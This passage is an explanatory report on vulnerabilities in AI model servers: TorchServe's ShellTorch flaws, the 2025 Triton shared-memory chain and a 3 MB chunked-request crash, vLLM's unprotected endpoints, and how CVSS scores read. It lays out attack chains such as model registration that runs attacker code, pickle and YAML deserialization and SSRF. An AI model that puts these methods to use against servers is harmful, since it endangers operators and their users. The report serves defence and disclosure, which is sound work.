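# Vulnerabilities in production model servers: TorchServe, Triton, vLLM and related systems

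## What a model server does and where it can be attacked

A model server, or inference server, is a program that loads trained AI models and answers requests to them over a network. A trained model is a folder of files containing mostly numbers, called weights, along with some configuration and sometimes code. The server reads these files into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), runs the model on requests from applications such as chatbots or fraud-detection systems, and returns the answers, usually for many users at once. Many companies use open-source model servers instead of writing their own, so a single programming mistake can appear in many deployments.

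Since 2023 security researchers have found serious flaws in several of the most widely used projects. Some of the flaws let a stranger run commands on the server. Others leak memory, or hand one user's data to another. Six systems come up again and again:

- TorchServe serves models built with the machine-learning library PyTorch. Amazon and Meta operate it jointly, but according to its PyTorch project page nobody actively maintains it any more, and its owners plan no further security patches.
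- Triton Inference Server is NVIDIA's general-purpose server, which runs models from many different frameworks.
- vLLM serves large language models. The University of California, Berkeley contributed it to the PyTorch Foundation, which hosts it, and vLLM's *Governance Process* names twelve project leads.
- SGLang does much the same job. The non-profit LMSYS hosts it, and SGLang's developers put its use at more than 400,000 GPUs.
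- TensorRT-LLM is NVIDIA's own software for running language models on NVIDIA GPUs.
- LMDeploy comes from the InternLM team at Shanghai AI Laboratory.

The last four are best known as inference engines, the parts of a model server that schedule requests and run the model on GPUs, but all four also come with a front end that accepts requests over HTTP. TorchServe can run vLLM or TensorRT-LLM inside itself. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) reports more than 5.6 million installs of vLLM a month. This is the project's own figure, and it counts downloads, many of them automated, rather than running servers.

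### From request to reply

vLLM makes a good example because its developers describe the layout process by process in vLLM's *Architecture Overview*. Suppose a customer types a question into a company's chatbot. The chatbot sends an HTTP request to vLLM's API server, a process that cuts the text into tokens (the numbered word fragments a language model works with) and, if the customer attached a picture, loads that too. The API server then passes the request to a second process, the engine core, through a ZeroMQ socket. ZeroMQ is a messaging library that many inference engines use between their own processes and machines.

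The engine core contains the scheduler, which runs in a continuous loop. At each step, it picks the requests that will get GPU time and groups requests from different users into one batch, because a single request would leave much of a GPU's capacity unused. It sends the batch to the worker processes, one per GPU. Each worker holds the model's weights, or its share of them, and does the computation. Each step extends the answer to every request in the batch. The results go back to the API server, which streams them to the chatbot as text.

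In this design, a machine with four GPUs working on one copy of a model runs six processes: one API server, one engine core and four workers. With eight GPUs and four copies of the model, it runs 17 processes, and every API server connects to every engine core. These processes form a small network behind the single address that the customer sees.

The engine core also manages the KV cache. To produce each new token, a language model needs intermediate results, called "keys" and "values", for all the text before it. The cache stores them so that the model doesn't have to reprocess that text. vLLM can also reuse them between requests. If a thousand customers' prompts all begin with the same two pages of company instructions, the server can process those pages once. This saves a lot of computing time, but it also means that different users' requests share state inside one program. Zhao, Zhao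 and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* that this makes the serving software a security boundary in its own right, because it determines which requests share cached results and which users are in the same batch.

Large operators sometimes split the work on one request between machines, which is called disaggregated serving. One machine might process a 50-page contract and build the KV cache for it, then send that cache over the network to a second machine, which generates a summary. The two steps load the hardware differently, so splitting them lets an operator size each group of machines separately. The split also adds a network port that carries data derived from users' text. By default, vLLM's port for these transfers uses an address that only the machine itself can reach, so an operator who spreads the work over several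 machines has to change the address.

TorchServe runs separate APIs for inference and management. Triton passes each request to a "backend" for the model's framework. Its Python backend and the process that runs the model exchange data through a shared memory region, a named block of memory that several processes on one machine can read and write.

### Four ways in

Most of the severe flaws in model servers allow remote code execution, which means an attacker can run commands of their choice on the machine over a network. For example, an attacker could send the server a message that makes it start a program they chose, with all the permissions of the account that runs the model. These flaws arise in one of four places where an attacker can supply data.

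#### The inference endpoint

The address that accepts prompts has to be open to users, so operators cannot simply block it with a firewall. An attacker needs only the access a customer has. Zhao and colleagues tested what an unprivileged client could do by sending only valid requests to documented addresses. They built an automated tester that varies the timing and overlap of requests, and reported 15 potential vulnerabilities in vLLM and SGLang, 10 of which the developers confirmed.

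A request can also contain an address for the server to visit. This can allow server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes the server fetch an address the attacker chose. For example, a user of an image-reading model normally sends a link to a photograph. An attacker instead sends a link to an internal company page, which the attacker can't reach but the server can because it is inside the company's network. vLLM's *Security* guide therefore recommends a list of permitted domains. It also suggests turning off redirects, because a permitted site could redirect the server to a forbidden one.

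#### The management API

The management API is the network interface through which an operator loads, unloads and configures models while the server runs. An attacker who can reach it may be able to run commands on the server. PyTorch's *Security Policy* for TorchServe explains that the server executes whatever Python code a model archive contains and, by default, accepts archives from any web address. Later versions require a token and do not allow new models to be registered after startup unless the operator enables this.

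Triton has three settings for model control. With "none", the default, the set of models stays fixed after startup. With "poll", the server watches a folder for changes, and with "explicit", it accepts commands to load and unload models. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* warns that both "poll" and "explicit" can lead to arbitrary code execution.

vLLM is a messier case, because it mixes user-facing and administrative functions on one port. An operator can set an API key, but the key covers only paths that begin with /v1, /v2, /inference or /cohere. The same port also offers /pause, which stops the server from generating text, and /update_weights, which can change the model's behaviour, and neither checks the key. Nor does /invocations, which runs the same inference as the protected paths. An operator who sets a key and opens the port to the internet has therefore protected much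 less than it seems. vLLM's developers say so plainly, and recommend a reverse proxy, a separate program in front of the server that lets through only the paths on an approved list.

#### The internal sockets

The connections between API servers, engine cores and workers were meant only for trusted programs, and many of them perform no checks. Whether a stranger can reach them depends largely on which network addresses the program binds its sockets to. A machine usually has several addresses: one that works only from the machine itself (127.0.0.1), one on the company's private network, and perhaps a public one. Binding to all interfaces, written as 0.0.0.0 or tcp://*, means listening on every one of them. If a model server runs on a cloud machine with a public address and binds an internal socket to all interfaces, anyone on the internet can send bytes to that socket unless a firewall blocks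 them.

A model server can expose a service to the network without the engineer choosing to. vLLM uses PyTorch's distributed computing component even on a single machine, and that component can open a service that listens on all network interfaces by default. It has no authorization step, does not encrypt its messages and accepts connections from anywhere. PyTorch's developers intended this, because they built the component for private networks and left out authorization for speed.

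Deserialization is the rebuilding of program objects from stored or transmitted bytes. A scheduler might pack a description of the next batch into bytes, which a worker on another machine unpacks. With a plain format such as JSON, the worker gets back text, numbers and lists. With pickle, Python's built-in format, the bytes can also contain code that runs during unpacking. A process that unpickles whatever arrives on an exposed socket therefore allows remote code execution by anyone who can connect.

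#### The model files

An attacker can also publish a poisoned model instead of attacking the server over the network. When an engineer downloads the model from a public site and loads it, any code in it runs on the company's own machine. NVIDIA says that Triton provides no sandbox (an isolated environment) for such code, and PyTorch's developers warn that running TorchServe in a container does not guarantee isolation either. vLLM's trust_remote_code setting controls whether Python code shipped with a model may run when the model is loaded. vLLM's cache folders need the same care as the model, since it loads their contents without an integrity check and some of the formats can carry code.

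### What an attacker gains

Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* lists four consequences of a takeover: theft of the model, interception of the data it processes, manipulation of its answers, and a foothold for attacks on other systems. Wiz, which sells cloud security, inferred these from what control of a server would allow rather than from an attack on a real victim. The reasoning is sound. The weights have to be in memory for the model to run, and for a company that trained its own model, they may be the most valuable thing on the machine. The server also receives prompts in readable form, even if they were encrypted in transit. vLLM's developers state that it does not isolate tenants from each other, so if several customers share one vLLM process, a takeover exposes all of them.

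Stolen credentials can extend the damage well beyond the model. Operators often give a server passwords and access keys through environment variables, which a program inherits when it starts. When vLLM uses Ray, a framework for distributed Python programs, to spread work across machines, one version of its launcher copies nearly all of the main process's environment variables to every worker. An attacker who takes over one worker may then find cloud-storage keys that the operator meant to keep on another machine.

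A cloud virtual machine can also obtain its own access credentials from the metadata service, at a cloud-internal address that is commonly 169.254.169.254. Code running on the machine can request these credentials directly. An attacker with SSRF may be able to make the server request them, so a flaw that only lets an attacker fetch web pages through the server can lead to access to a cloud account. The permissions that the operator attached to the machine determine what the credentials allow.

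A foothold on a private network is useful to an attacker because the other servers there often accept requests from machines on the same network without checking them. NVIDIA designed Triton to sit behind a gateway that handles authorization and passes on only validated requests, so an attacker who controls a machine behind the gateway doesn't have to get past it. NVIDIA therefore advises operators to run Triton under an account without administrator rights and to limit which outside addresses it can contact.

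### How to read a CVSS score

Published vulnerabilities get a public identifier, the CVE number, and usually a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Scores from 9.0 up count as critical. The non-profit FIRST owns the system, and FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* gives the formula. An analyst answers eight questions about the flaw, and each answer has a fixed constant. These are the answers behind a 9.8:

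| Metric | Question | Answer | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | From how far away can the attack come? | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Does success depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | Does the attacker need an account first? | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | Does another person have to do something? | None | 0.85 |
| Scope | Does the harm reach systems under a different security authority? | Unchanged | selects the formula |
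| Confidentiality | How much can the attacker read? | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity | How much can the attacker alter? | High | 0.56 |
| Availability | How far can the attacker shut the system down? | High | 0.56 |

The first four constants give the exploitability part and the last three the impact part:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] ≈ 5.87

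The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8 under the rules. If the harm crossed into a system under a different security authority, a second formula would apply and give 10.0.

The score does not depend on how many servers are exposed or whether anyone has attacked one. If a flaw works only in a particular configuration, the analyst must assume the server is configured that way. The specification requires the answer "Network" even if the attacker must already be inside the company's own network. A flaw in an internal socket can therefore score 9.8 although most operators keep that socket behind a firewall.

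However, FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) excludes unreasonable configurations, meaning those that disable security features or go against the vendor's explicit instructions. vLLM's developers tell operators never to turn on its development mode in production, so a flaw that needs this mode arguably should not get the full score. Careful analysts could disagree about whether binding to all interfaces is reasonable, because the developers warn against exposing internal ports, but a component that vLLM depends on can open one by default.

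Operators can adjust the score for their own situation. If the server sits on a secure network that the internet cannot reach, FIRST's guide allows them to change the attack vector from "network" to "adjacent", which lowers the 9.8 to 8.8. A separate adjustment covers the state of exploit code, but even its lowest setting, for a purely theoretical exploit, only lowers the 9.8 to 9.0. Readers rarely see either adjustment because the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes only the base score. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* page states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". NVD analysts also assume the worst when a vendor withholds details, and they give a flaw a 10.0 if the vendor reveals nothing about it.

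A CVSS score of 9.8 is more than a guess, since analysts are supposed to count only harm that they are confident an attacker could cause. But they can gain that confidence by reading the code, so the score doesn't show that anyone has run a command on a server. Evidence of that would come from a demonstration by the discoverer, a reproduction by the vendor, or logs of a real attack. Wiz, for instance, wrote that the Triton flaws it found could "potentially" give an attacker complete control, and withheld the details of the final step.

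A CVSS score can also understate how serious a flaw is. FIRST's guide gives the example of a flaw that makes a web server reveal its administrator's password to anyone who asks. It scores 7.5 because the analyst may count only the disclosure and may not assume that the attacker finds somewhere to use the password. The same reasoning can keep the score low for an SSRF flaw that exposes cloud credentials, even where those credentials give access to far more than the server itself. Scores can also understate the danger of flaws that work in combination, because each flaw is scored separately. The guide permits but does not require a joint score for such a chain, based on the easiest way in and the worst result.

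## ShellTorch: the open management interface in TorchServe

In July 2023 Oligo Security, which sells software that detects attacks on running programs, told Amazon and Meta that an attacker could take over a TorchServe server. Oligo published the findings on 3 October 2023 under the name ShellTorch. The attack needed no password and worked on a server set up according to the official installation guide.

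### The management port

TorchServe listens on three HTTP ports. Port 8080 serves the inference API, which takes prediction requests, port 8081 serves the management API, and port 8082 reports performance figures. According to PyTorch's *TorchServe REST API* documentation, the inference and management APIs are both "accessible only from localhost by default", meaning only from the machine itself.

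Oligo Security's researchers followed the step-by-step guide, using one of the project's own samples, and found all three ports bound to all interfaces. The settings file, config.properties, caused this by setting each port's address to 0.0.0.0. TorchServe's Docker image, which packages the program with everything it needs, had the same problem. Its startup script made the problem harder to notice by always printing the address 127.0.0.1:8081, whatever address the server was using.

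The management API also required no login. Kroll, a consultancy whose testers examined TorchServe in 2024, notes that this is very common among inference servers and suggests that checking a password on every request could slow predictions too much. That is a fair defence for the inference port but a weak one for the management port, because operators register models only occasionally and a check there would cause no noticeable delay. Kroll also points out that a company's applications usually run on different machines from its expensive GPUs. Operators therefore eventually have to make the server reachable from another machine, and the quickest way is to bind it to all interfaces.

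### How registering a model runs code

An operator can register a model by giving TorchServe a web address to download it from. The developers intended this mainly for models kept in Amazon's S3 storage service. The allowed_urls setting lists the permitted addresses, but by default it permitted any file path or web address. The documentation listed it under "performance tuning", where an operator looking for security settings would be unlikely to find it.

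This default is CVE-2023-43654. MITRE's *TorchServe Server-Side Request Forgery* (2023), the official record of the flaw, covers versions 0.1.0 to 0.8.1. An attacker usually wants SSRF in order to read something behind a company's firewall. With TorchServe, the attacker can instead make the server fetch the attacker's own file and then run it:

1. The attacker prepares a model archive, a compressed file that contains the model's weights and a Python file called a handler. The handler tells TorchServe how to prepare the input and run the model.
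2. The attacker puts the archive on a web server and asks port 8081 to register a model from that address.
3. TorchServe compares the address with allowed_urls, which permits everything, and downloads the archive into its model folder.
4. TorchServe starts a worker process for the new model. The worker runs the handler's setup function, including any commands that the attacker added to it.

In the last step, TorchServe runs any Python code in the archive, as it is designed to do. The flaws were in who could register an archive and where the archive could come from.

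Kroll's testers demonstrated this on their own machine by editing the Python file that defines an image classifier so that it also printed the machine's list of user accounts. They registered the altered model and sent it a photograph of a kitten. The model returned a normal answer, with "tabby" as its best guess at 28%, which would have given a user no reason to suspect anything. The list of accounts appeared in the server's log.

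In a second test, they left the Python code alone and planted a command in the weights, which PyTorch commonly stores using pickle. According to the log, the command ran 13 seconds after they registered the model. Checking an archive's Python files is therefore not enough to establish that it is safe.

Kroll found it hard to call any of this a vulnerability, since the application works that way. The same reasoning applies to any model server that loads new models on command, including Triton in its "explicit" mode. Kroll argues that loading a model from an outside source is like running an unknown program. This describes the risk well, but it excuses TorchServe's developers only if operators knew that strangers could load models, and the documentation had stated that strangers could not.

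### The YAML route

Oligo Security found a second way to run code, which did not depend on the handler. TorchServe lets operators chain several models into a workflow, for example one that translates a sentence and then classifies the translation. A workflow archive describes the chain in YAML, a text format for settings. TorchServe's Java front end used the SnakeYAML library to read this description.

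Besides listing names and numbers, a YAML file can name a Java class (a template for a program object) and make the SnakeYAML library create an object of that class. SnakeYAML has a safe mode that blocks this, but TorchServe's developers had used the default mode, which allows it. An attacker could therefore name a class built into Java that fetches code from a web address and runs it. The researchers found three places in TorchServe that read YAML this way and concentrated on the one that runs when someone registers a workflow.

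The TorchServe case involved a known flaw in a third-party library, SnakeYAML, already listed as CVE-2022-1471. The flaw gave an attacker who could reach the management port very little extra, because anyone able to register a workflow could already put commands in its handler. It was more useful for hiding an attack, since an engineer who checks a model's Python code might not check its YAML settings file. Oligo's researchers uploaded a model with a malicious YAML file to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and found that the site did not scan the file. They say they could have infected many users but did not want to harm the site's credibility.

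They also found a flaw, of a type known as ZipSlip, in how TorchServe unpacked archives. A file name inside an archive can include instructions to move up to a parent folder, and TorchServe followed them without checking where the file would end up. An attacker could use this to overwrite a Python file elsewhere on the machine and wait for a program to load it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1972* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, gives this flaw a CVSS score of only 5.3. The developers fixed it in version 0.9.0, which checks each file's path before extracting it.

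### What the fixes changed

The developers fixed the YAML flaw first, on 8 August 2023, one day after Oligo sent its full report, and released the fix on 28 August in version 0.8.2. Safety CLI's copy of the release notes includes a move to version 2 of SnakeYAML and a new warning when the operator leaves allowed_urls at its default. The default itself did not change, so a server running 0.8.2 with its management port open would still download and run a stranger's model.

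Meta changed the address of the management port separately, on 2 October, the day before Oligo went public. In *ShellTorch Patch Availability*, on PyTorch's developer forum, Monroe asked on behalf of Intel whether a fuller fix was coming, because the company did not want to patch twice. A TorchServe developer replied that version 0.8.2 had patched all the major issues. The team had since replaced 0.0.0.0 with 127.0.0.1 in the documentation and examples, which did not require a new release.

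This reply also helps explain why the documentation and the guide disagree. If the team could close the port without releasing new software, the program's built-in address was probably always localhost, as documented, and the open address came from the settings files supplied with it. In that case, Oligo Security's claim that the attack worked on "any default Torchserve server" is too broad. But many people install software by copying the example, and Amazon and Google had included the open setting in their own container images.

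Meta told reporters that the August patches had made the attack moot (its full statement is in SecurityWeek's *Critical TorchServe Flaws Could Expose AI Infrastructure of Major Companies*). AWS's *Reported TorchServe Issue (CVE-2023-43654)* (2023) likewise told customers that version 0.8.2 "resolves these issues". Both companies were right about the YAML route but wrong about the simpler route through the handler. MITRE's record of the flaw supports Oligo on the handler route, because it describes the change in 0.8.2 as a warning.

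Correcting an example also does nothing for an operator who has already copied the old version. Such operators had to edit their own config.properties file, and Oligo Security recommended two lines:

```
management_address=http://127.0.0.1:8081
allowed_urls=https://s3.amazonaws.com/your-bucket/.*
```

The first line makes the management port reachable only from the machine itself. The second limits where models can come from, and "your-bucket" stands for the company's own storage folder. Oligo's sample for the second line allowed every address on s3.amazonaws.com and PyTorch's own site, and Oligo told readers to substitute the addresses they use. A server using the sample unchanged would still accept models from any Amazon customer with storage at that address, including an attacker. The version above follows Kroll's example, which names a single bucket.

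The developers also tell operators who use Docker to map the container's ports to localhost when they start it. This step is needed because a container has its own internal network addresses, and Docker's port mapping determines which of its ports can be reached from outside.

### How many servers were exposed?

In its announcement, Oligo Security refers to "thousands" of vulnerable servers open to the public, and elsewhere to "tens of thousands" of exposed IP addresses, many of them belonging to Fortune 500 companies.

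The company's later technical account shows where each figure came from. TorchServe answers an empty request to its management API with a distinctive error message. Oligo Security searched for this message on Censys, a service that continually scans the internet and stores the replies, and found thousands of matches. The larger figure came from what the company calls a simple IP scanner. The company does not give an exact count for that scan or explain how the scanner identified a vulnerable server.

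The Censys figure is better supported because Oligo published the search and anyone could repeat it. But the search counts servers that returned a certain message, without checking their version or allowed_urls setting. It is also not limited to port 8081, so it would include any other TorchServe port that gives the same reply. TorchServe had no login by default at the time, so a stranger who could reach the management port could usually use it. Thousands of TorchServe servers were probably open to the internet, and many of them were probably vulnerable. "Tens of thousands" may be correct, but Oligo did not publish enough to check it.

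Oligo published a scan and a working attack on its own test servers, which together show that break-ins to other people's TorchServe servers were possible. Its announcement also makes a stronger claim, "we were able to compromise TorchServe servers around the world", which taken literally would mean that Oligo carried out such break-ins. Its suggestion that the flaws might affect "millions of services" is a guess about how many applications depend on these servers.

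### The severity scores

Both published severity scores for CVE-2023-43654 are in the critical range. NVD gives it 9.8, the same figure as Oligo, and GitHub, which issued the CVE number for the project, gives it 10.0. The two scores differ only because GitHub, unlike NVD, judged that the harm reaches systems under a different security authority. SecurityWeek reported that PyTorch's developers had rated the flaw "high", one step below Oligo's "critical", but the published scores don't support this.

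Oligo used the project's own score of 9.9 for the YAML flaw. The project's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-4mqg-h5jf-j9m7* (2023), is a little inconsistent. Its title calls the flaw "pre-auth", meaning that an attacker doesn't need to log in, but the score was calculated for an attacker with a basic account. If no account were needed, the score would be 10.0. The Register reported lower scores for the same weakness in SnakeYAML itself, 8.3 from Google and 9.8 from NVD. A library is harder to score than a server because the danger depends on how other programs use it.

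The more important disagreement was over who should have prevented the attack. The official CVE-2023-43654 record scores the flaw 10.0 but makes the user responsible for setting allowed_urls. Oligo blamed the default, and it has the better case, because operators can only be responsible for a setting they know about, and this one was listed as a performance option on a port that the documentation described as private.

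### Attacks after publication

Amazon and Meta asked Oligo to hold back the technical details to give users time to update. On 13 October 2023, only ten days after the announcement, Rapid7's *Metasploit Weekly Wrap-Up* (2023) introduced a ready-made attack on TorchServe. Metasploit is a free collection of attack programs that security testers use to check their own systems, but criminals can download it too. The module combined the open port, the unrestricted download and the YAML flaw.

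The module relied on the YAML flaw, so it should have failed against servers running version 0.8.2. Oligo later described the handler route in detail and called it easier because it needed one fewer flaw. Updating to 0.8.2 would not have blocked that route.

Attackers were still trying to exploit the 2023 flaw, CVE-2023-43654, three years later. The vulnerability database GCVE (2023) has kept its entry on the flaw up to date and includes observations from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that runs decoy servers to record attempted attacks. Shadowserver first recorded attempts on 26 November 2025 and most recently on 20 October 2026, when its decoys received 48 connections. The stated confidence in this evidence is 70%. The connections show that someone is looking for vulnerable TorchServe servers, but not how many real servers have been compromised. The US government's list of vulnerabilities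 known to have been exploited does not include the flaw.

### The 2024 flaws

Kroll's testers found two more problems in 2024, which together undermined the two configuration lines Oligo had recommended. AWS's *Issue with PyTorch TorchServe* (2024) lists versions 0.3.0 to 0.10.0 as affected by both problems.

CVE-2024-35199 involved two more open ports, 7070 and 7071. TorchServe uses them to accept commands over gRPC, a protocol that programs use to call functions in one another. They offer the same inference and management functions as the HTTP ports. When an operator ran TorchServe directly instead of in Docker, it bound both gRPC ports to all interfaces. The management_address line in the settings file covers only the HTTP port, so an operator who had closed port 8081 in 2023 could still have had an open management API on port 7071. Kroll sent port 7071 a request to register a file that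 did not exist. The server replied that it could not download the file, which showed that it had accepted the command without a login.

CVE-2024-35198 allowed requests to bypass allowed_urls. In a file path, two dots mean "go up to the parent folder". If an address began with a permitted location and then used the dots to leave it, TorchServe would still save the file in its model folder. A second request could then refer to the saved file by name. Kroll's example started from a permitted temporary folder and reached a file in a user's home folder. Because that file was already on the machine, the example does not show that the bypass could fetch a model from a different website.

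OSV's *CVE-2024-35198* (2024) lists a score of 9.8 for the bypass, and *CVE-2024-35199* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists 8.2 for the open port. These scores are misleading for an operator deciding which flaw to fix first, because an attacker must reach a management port to use the bypass, and the lower-scoring flaw left a port open. Version 0.11.0 fixed both.

### From safer defaults to the end of maintenance

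On 18 July 2024, nearly a year after Oligo's first report, the developers released version 0.11.1. By default, this version requires a token (a secret string that acts as a password) and accepts no new models after startup. Either change would have stopped the ShellTorch attack on a server with default settings, even if port 8081 was open to the internet.

Sources disagree about the default for allowed_urls in TorchServe 0.11.1. Kroll says that this version refuses to load remote models until the operator sets a list of permitted addresses. But PyTorch's developers say in the version's security policy that TorchServe still accepts models from all addresses by default. An operator who has turned model registration back on should therefore set the list explicitly.

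Operators can also undo the new protection by copying an example, as they could in 2023. PyTorch's front page for TorchServe has three sample commands for serving a Llama language model, and all three switch the token off. This is less dangerous than the original mistake because the server still blocks new models by default, but anyone who can reach its inference port can use the model without a token.

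TorchServe is no longer maintained, so nobody is likely to correct these examples or release another version. It includes many third-party libraries, and it inherited the SnakeYAML flaw from one of them. Its developers fixed that flaw in 2023, within weeks of hearing about it, but if researchers find a similar one in any of these libraries now, operators will have to patch TorchServe themselves or move to another server.

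## The 2025 flaws in Triton's Python backend and HTTP server

On 4 August 2025 NVIDIA announced fixes for 17 flaws in Triton. Two security companies published detailed accounts of attacks that relied on them. Wiz had found a way into the private memory of the component that runs Python models, and Trail of Bits had found that a 3 MB request could crash the whole server. Neither attack needed a password. Both depended on programming mistakes, most of them in how C++ code handles memory, whereas TorchServe had run strangers' code because its developers meant it to run any model it received.

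### How Triton runs a Python model

Triton has a separate backend for each framework, such as PyTorch or NVIDIA's TensorRT. The Python backend runs models written as ordinary Python code. According to Wiz, several other backends also depend on it, so a server may be using it even if the operator never installed a Python model. Its C++ half takes requests from Triton's core, and its other half, a separate process called the stub, loads and executes the model's Python code.

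An operating system normally keeps processes out of each other's memory. But the two halves of the backend constantly exchange requests and answers, and copying large arrays between them would be slow, so the backend creates a shared memory region that both can use. On Linux, this region appears as a file in /dev/shm, and any process with the right permissions can open it by name. The region holds the models' inputs and outputs, the queue of messages between the two halves, and the internal records they use to track where everything is.

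The region's name starts with "triton_python_backend_shm_region_" and ends with an identifier such as 4f50c226-b3d0-46e8-ac59-d4690b28b859. Identifiers in this format contain 122 random bits, which allows about 5 × 10³⁶ different names. A program already running on the machine could find the name by listing the folder, but a stranger on the network could not feasibly guess it, so the name worked much like a password.

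### An error message that gave away the name

Triton revealed the name of the Python backend's shared memory region to anyone who sent it a large enough request. The backend tries to enlarge this region when a request needs more room, and it reports an error if it cannot. Wiz's researchers found that this error went back to the client and contained the region's full name. NVIDIA listed the leak as CVE-2025-23320. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23320* (2025) also attributes it to a very large request that exceeds the shared memory limit.

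Detailed error messages help engineers find faults, and this one would have done little harm if it had appeared only in the server's log. An attack on vLLM also began with an error message that revealed too much to the client.

### How the attacker opens the region

The name is useful to a remote attacker only if some program on the machine will open the region for them. Triton would do this through a public feature meant for applications that run on the same machine as the server. A video analysis program, for example, can put each frame in a shared memory region for Triton to read, which is faster than sending the frame over HTTP. NVIDIA's *Shared-Memory Extension* describes how a client creates a region, registers it with Triton by name, and then refers to it in inference requests instead of including the data. The client can also have Triton write the model's output into the region.

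The documentation requires the client to create the region, but Triton did not check that the client had done so. A remote attacker could send the name of the Python backend's private region, and Triton would open and register it like any other region.

From then on, the attacker needed only ordinary inference requests. If a request takes its input from the private region, the model's output depends on the data stored there, and a model that returns its input nearly unchanged would reveal that data directly. A request can also direct its output to the region, in which case Triton overwrites part of the region with the model's output, which the attacker can influence by choosing the input. Every request in the sequence is a valid use of a documented API, so a filter for malformed traffic would not detect the attack.

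An outside customer has no legitimate reason to register shared memory on somebody else's server, and a gateway that forwarded only inference requests would have blocked the registration. Triton's authentication is optional for most of its HTTP endpoints and off by default, so a server without a gateway accepted the registration from anyone.

### From memory access to running commands

Wiz described two ways an attacker who can alter the region could turn that access into remote code execution. The first is to change the pointers, or memory addresses, that some records in the region contain. The backend then reads or writes at the new address, which can be outside the region. The second is to forge messages in the queue. Each half of the backend is designed to receive these messages from the other half, so a forged one might corrupt memory or trigger a legitimate operation that the attacker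 should not be able to start.

The two remaining CVEs in Wiz's chain fit this stage. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) describes an out-of-bounds write in the Python backend, meaning that the program writes outside the allocated block of memory. BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability chain in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server enables complete AI server takeover* lists CVE-2025-23334 as an out-of-bounds read.

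Wiz withheld the technical details of the final step. Its post reproduces the leaked error message and explains how an attacker could register the region, but does not show a command running on a Triton server.

On 15 May 2025, the day they reported the chain to NVIDIA, Wiz's researchers attacked Triton at Pwn2Own, a contest in Berlin in which researchers break into current products for prize money. Childs (2025) reports in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*, the organiser's daily report, that they could not get their exploit working in the time allowed. Childs does not identify the exploit, so it may or may not have been the same chain. An exploit that fails under a contest's time limit can also still work elsewhere.

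### What happened at Pwn2Own

A day later, Ho Xuan Ninh and Tri Dang of Qrious Secure demonstrated a Triton exploit that combined four bugs, winning $30,000. Childs called it the first full win against Triton.

The Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contest, later published advisories on the bugs the pair had reported. *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server SharedMemoryManager Error Message Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) covers CVE-2025-23320, the same leaking error message that Wiz had found. *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025) covers CVE-2025-23318, in which a crafted internal message makes the backend write past the end of a buffer. Combined with other flaws, this lets an attacker run code as root, the account with full administrator rights. The Zero Day Initiative also credits the pair with finding CVE-2025-23333,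 an out-of-bounds read in the function that loads data from shared memory.

These advisories probably account for three of the four bugs. The fourth may have been the missing check on who owns a region, because the leaked name is useless unless an attacker can open the region, but this is a guess. Ho and Dang appear to have started from the same error message as Wiz and to have used crafted internal messages, which Wiz had only described as a possibility. It is therefore reasonable to treat a takeover through the Python backend's shared memory as demonstrated, even though Wiz did not publish a demonstration.

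Other teams exploited Triton in different ways. *Breaking AI Inference Systems* (Ventuzelo and Benazzouz, 2025) lists seven attempts on Triton at the contest. Two failed and one was the full win. The other four worked but used bugs NVIDIA already knew about and had not yet patched, so each team received a reduced prize of $15,000. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz run FuzzingLabs, a security company whose team was one of the four.

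They attribute the overlap to an audit that NVIDIA carried out before the contest. After seeing that Triton and another of its products were among the targets, NVIDIA assigned four engineers to examine the code of both, and they found more than 20 bugs. The audit means that NVIDIA knew in mid-May of at least one bug that gave an attacker control of Triton. According to FuzzingLabs, the fix for the bug its team had used did not come out until September.

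### The 3 MB request

Trail of Bits found the two flaws it reported during a training exercise, described in its article *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)*. A security engineer in their first month at the company ran Semgrep, a program that searches source code for risky patterns, on Triton. Semgrep flagged several uses of the function alloca in the code that receives HTTP requests, including Triton's front end for Amazon's SageMaker service.

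Each thread of a program has a stack, a limited block of memory for short-lived data. The alloca function reserves stack space quickly but does not check whether enough is left, so it is safe only for small amounts. Triton used it for an amount that depended on the incoming request. It used libevent, the library that handles its HTTP traffic, to count the separate pieces of memory the request occupied, and reserved 16 bytes of stack for each piece.

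A typical request occupies one piece, so Triton would reserve only 16 bytes. The engineer at first considered the flaw theoretical, but then thought of chunked transfer encoding, which lets an HTTP client send a request in chunks without stating its total length in advance. The HTTP standard sets no limit on the number of chunks, and a client that sends thousands of tiny ones can cause libevent to store the request in thousands of pieces.

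A chunk can be as small as six bytes: one digit for its length, two bytes to end that line, one byte of data and two bytes to end the chunk. By trial and error, the engineer found that about 523,800 of these chunks crashed the server. The sizes work out as follows:

Size of the request = 523,800 × 6 = 3,142,800 bytes, or about 3 MB

Stack space reserved = 523,800 × 16 = 8,380,800 bytes

Linux commonly gives a stack 8 MiB, or 8,388,608 bytes. The reservation would leave 7,808 bytes, less than 0.1% of the stack, for everything else the thread was doing. The number the engineer found by experiment is therefore almost exactly the number expected for an 8 MiB stack. When the program tried to use memory beyond the end of the stack, the operating system stopped it, and the server went down. The engineer also confirmed in a debugger that the number of pieces matched the number of chunks.

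Anyone who could send a model an ordinary prompt or picture could do this. The same mistake affected the endpoints for listing, loading and unloading models, changing the logging settings, and registering shared memory. Blocking those endpoints at a gateway would still have left the inference endpoint open, because users need it. A size limit would not have helped much either, since many photographs are 3 MB or larger. A proxy that combines all the chunks into a single block before forwarding them might have prevented the crash, but Trail of Bits did not report testing one.

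### Two scores of 9.8 for a crash

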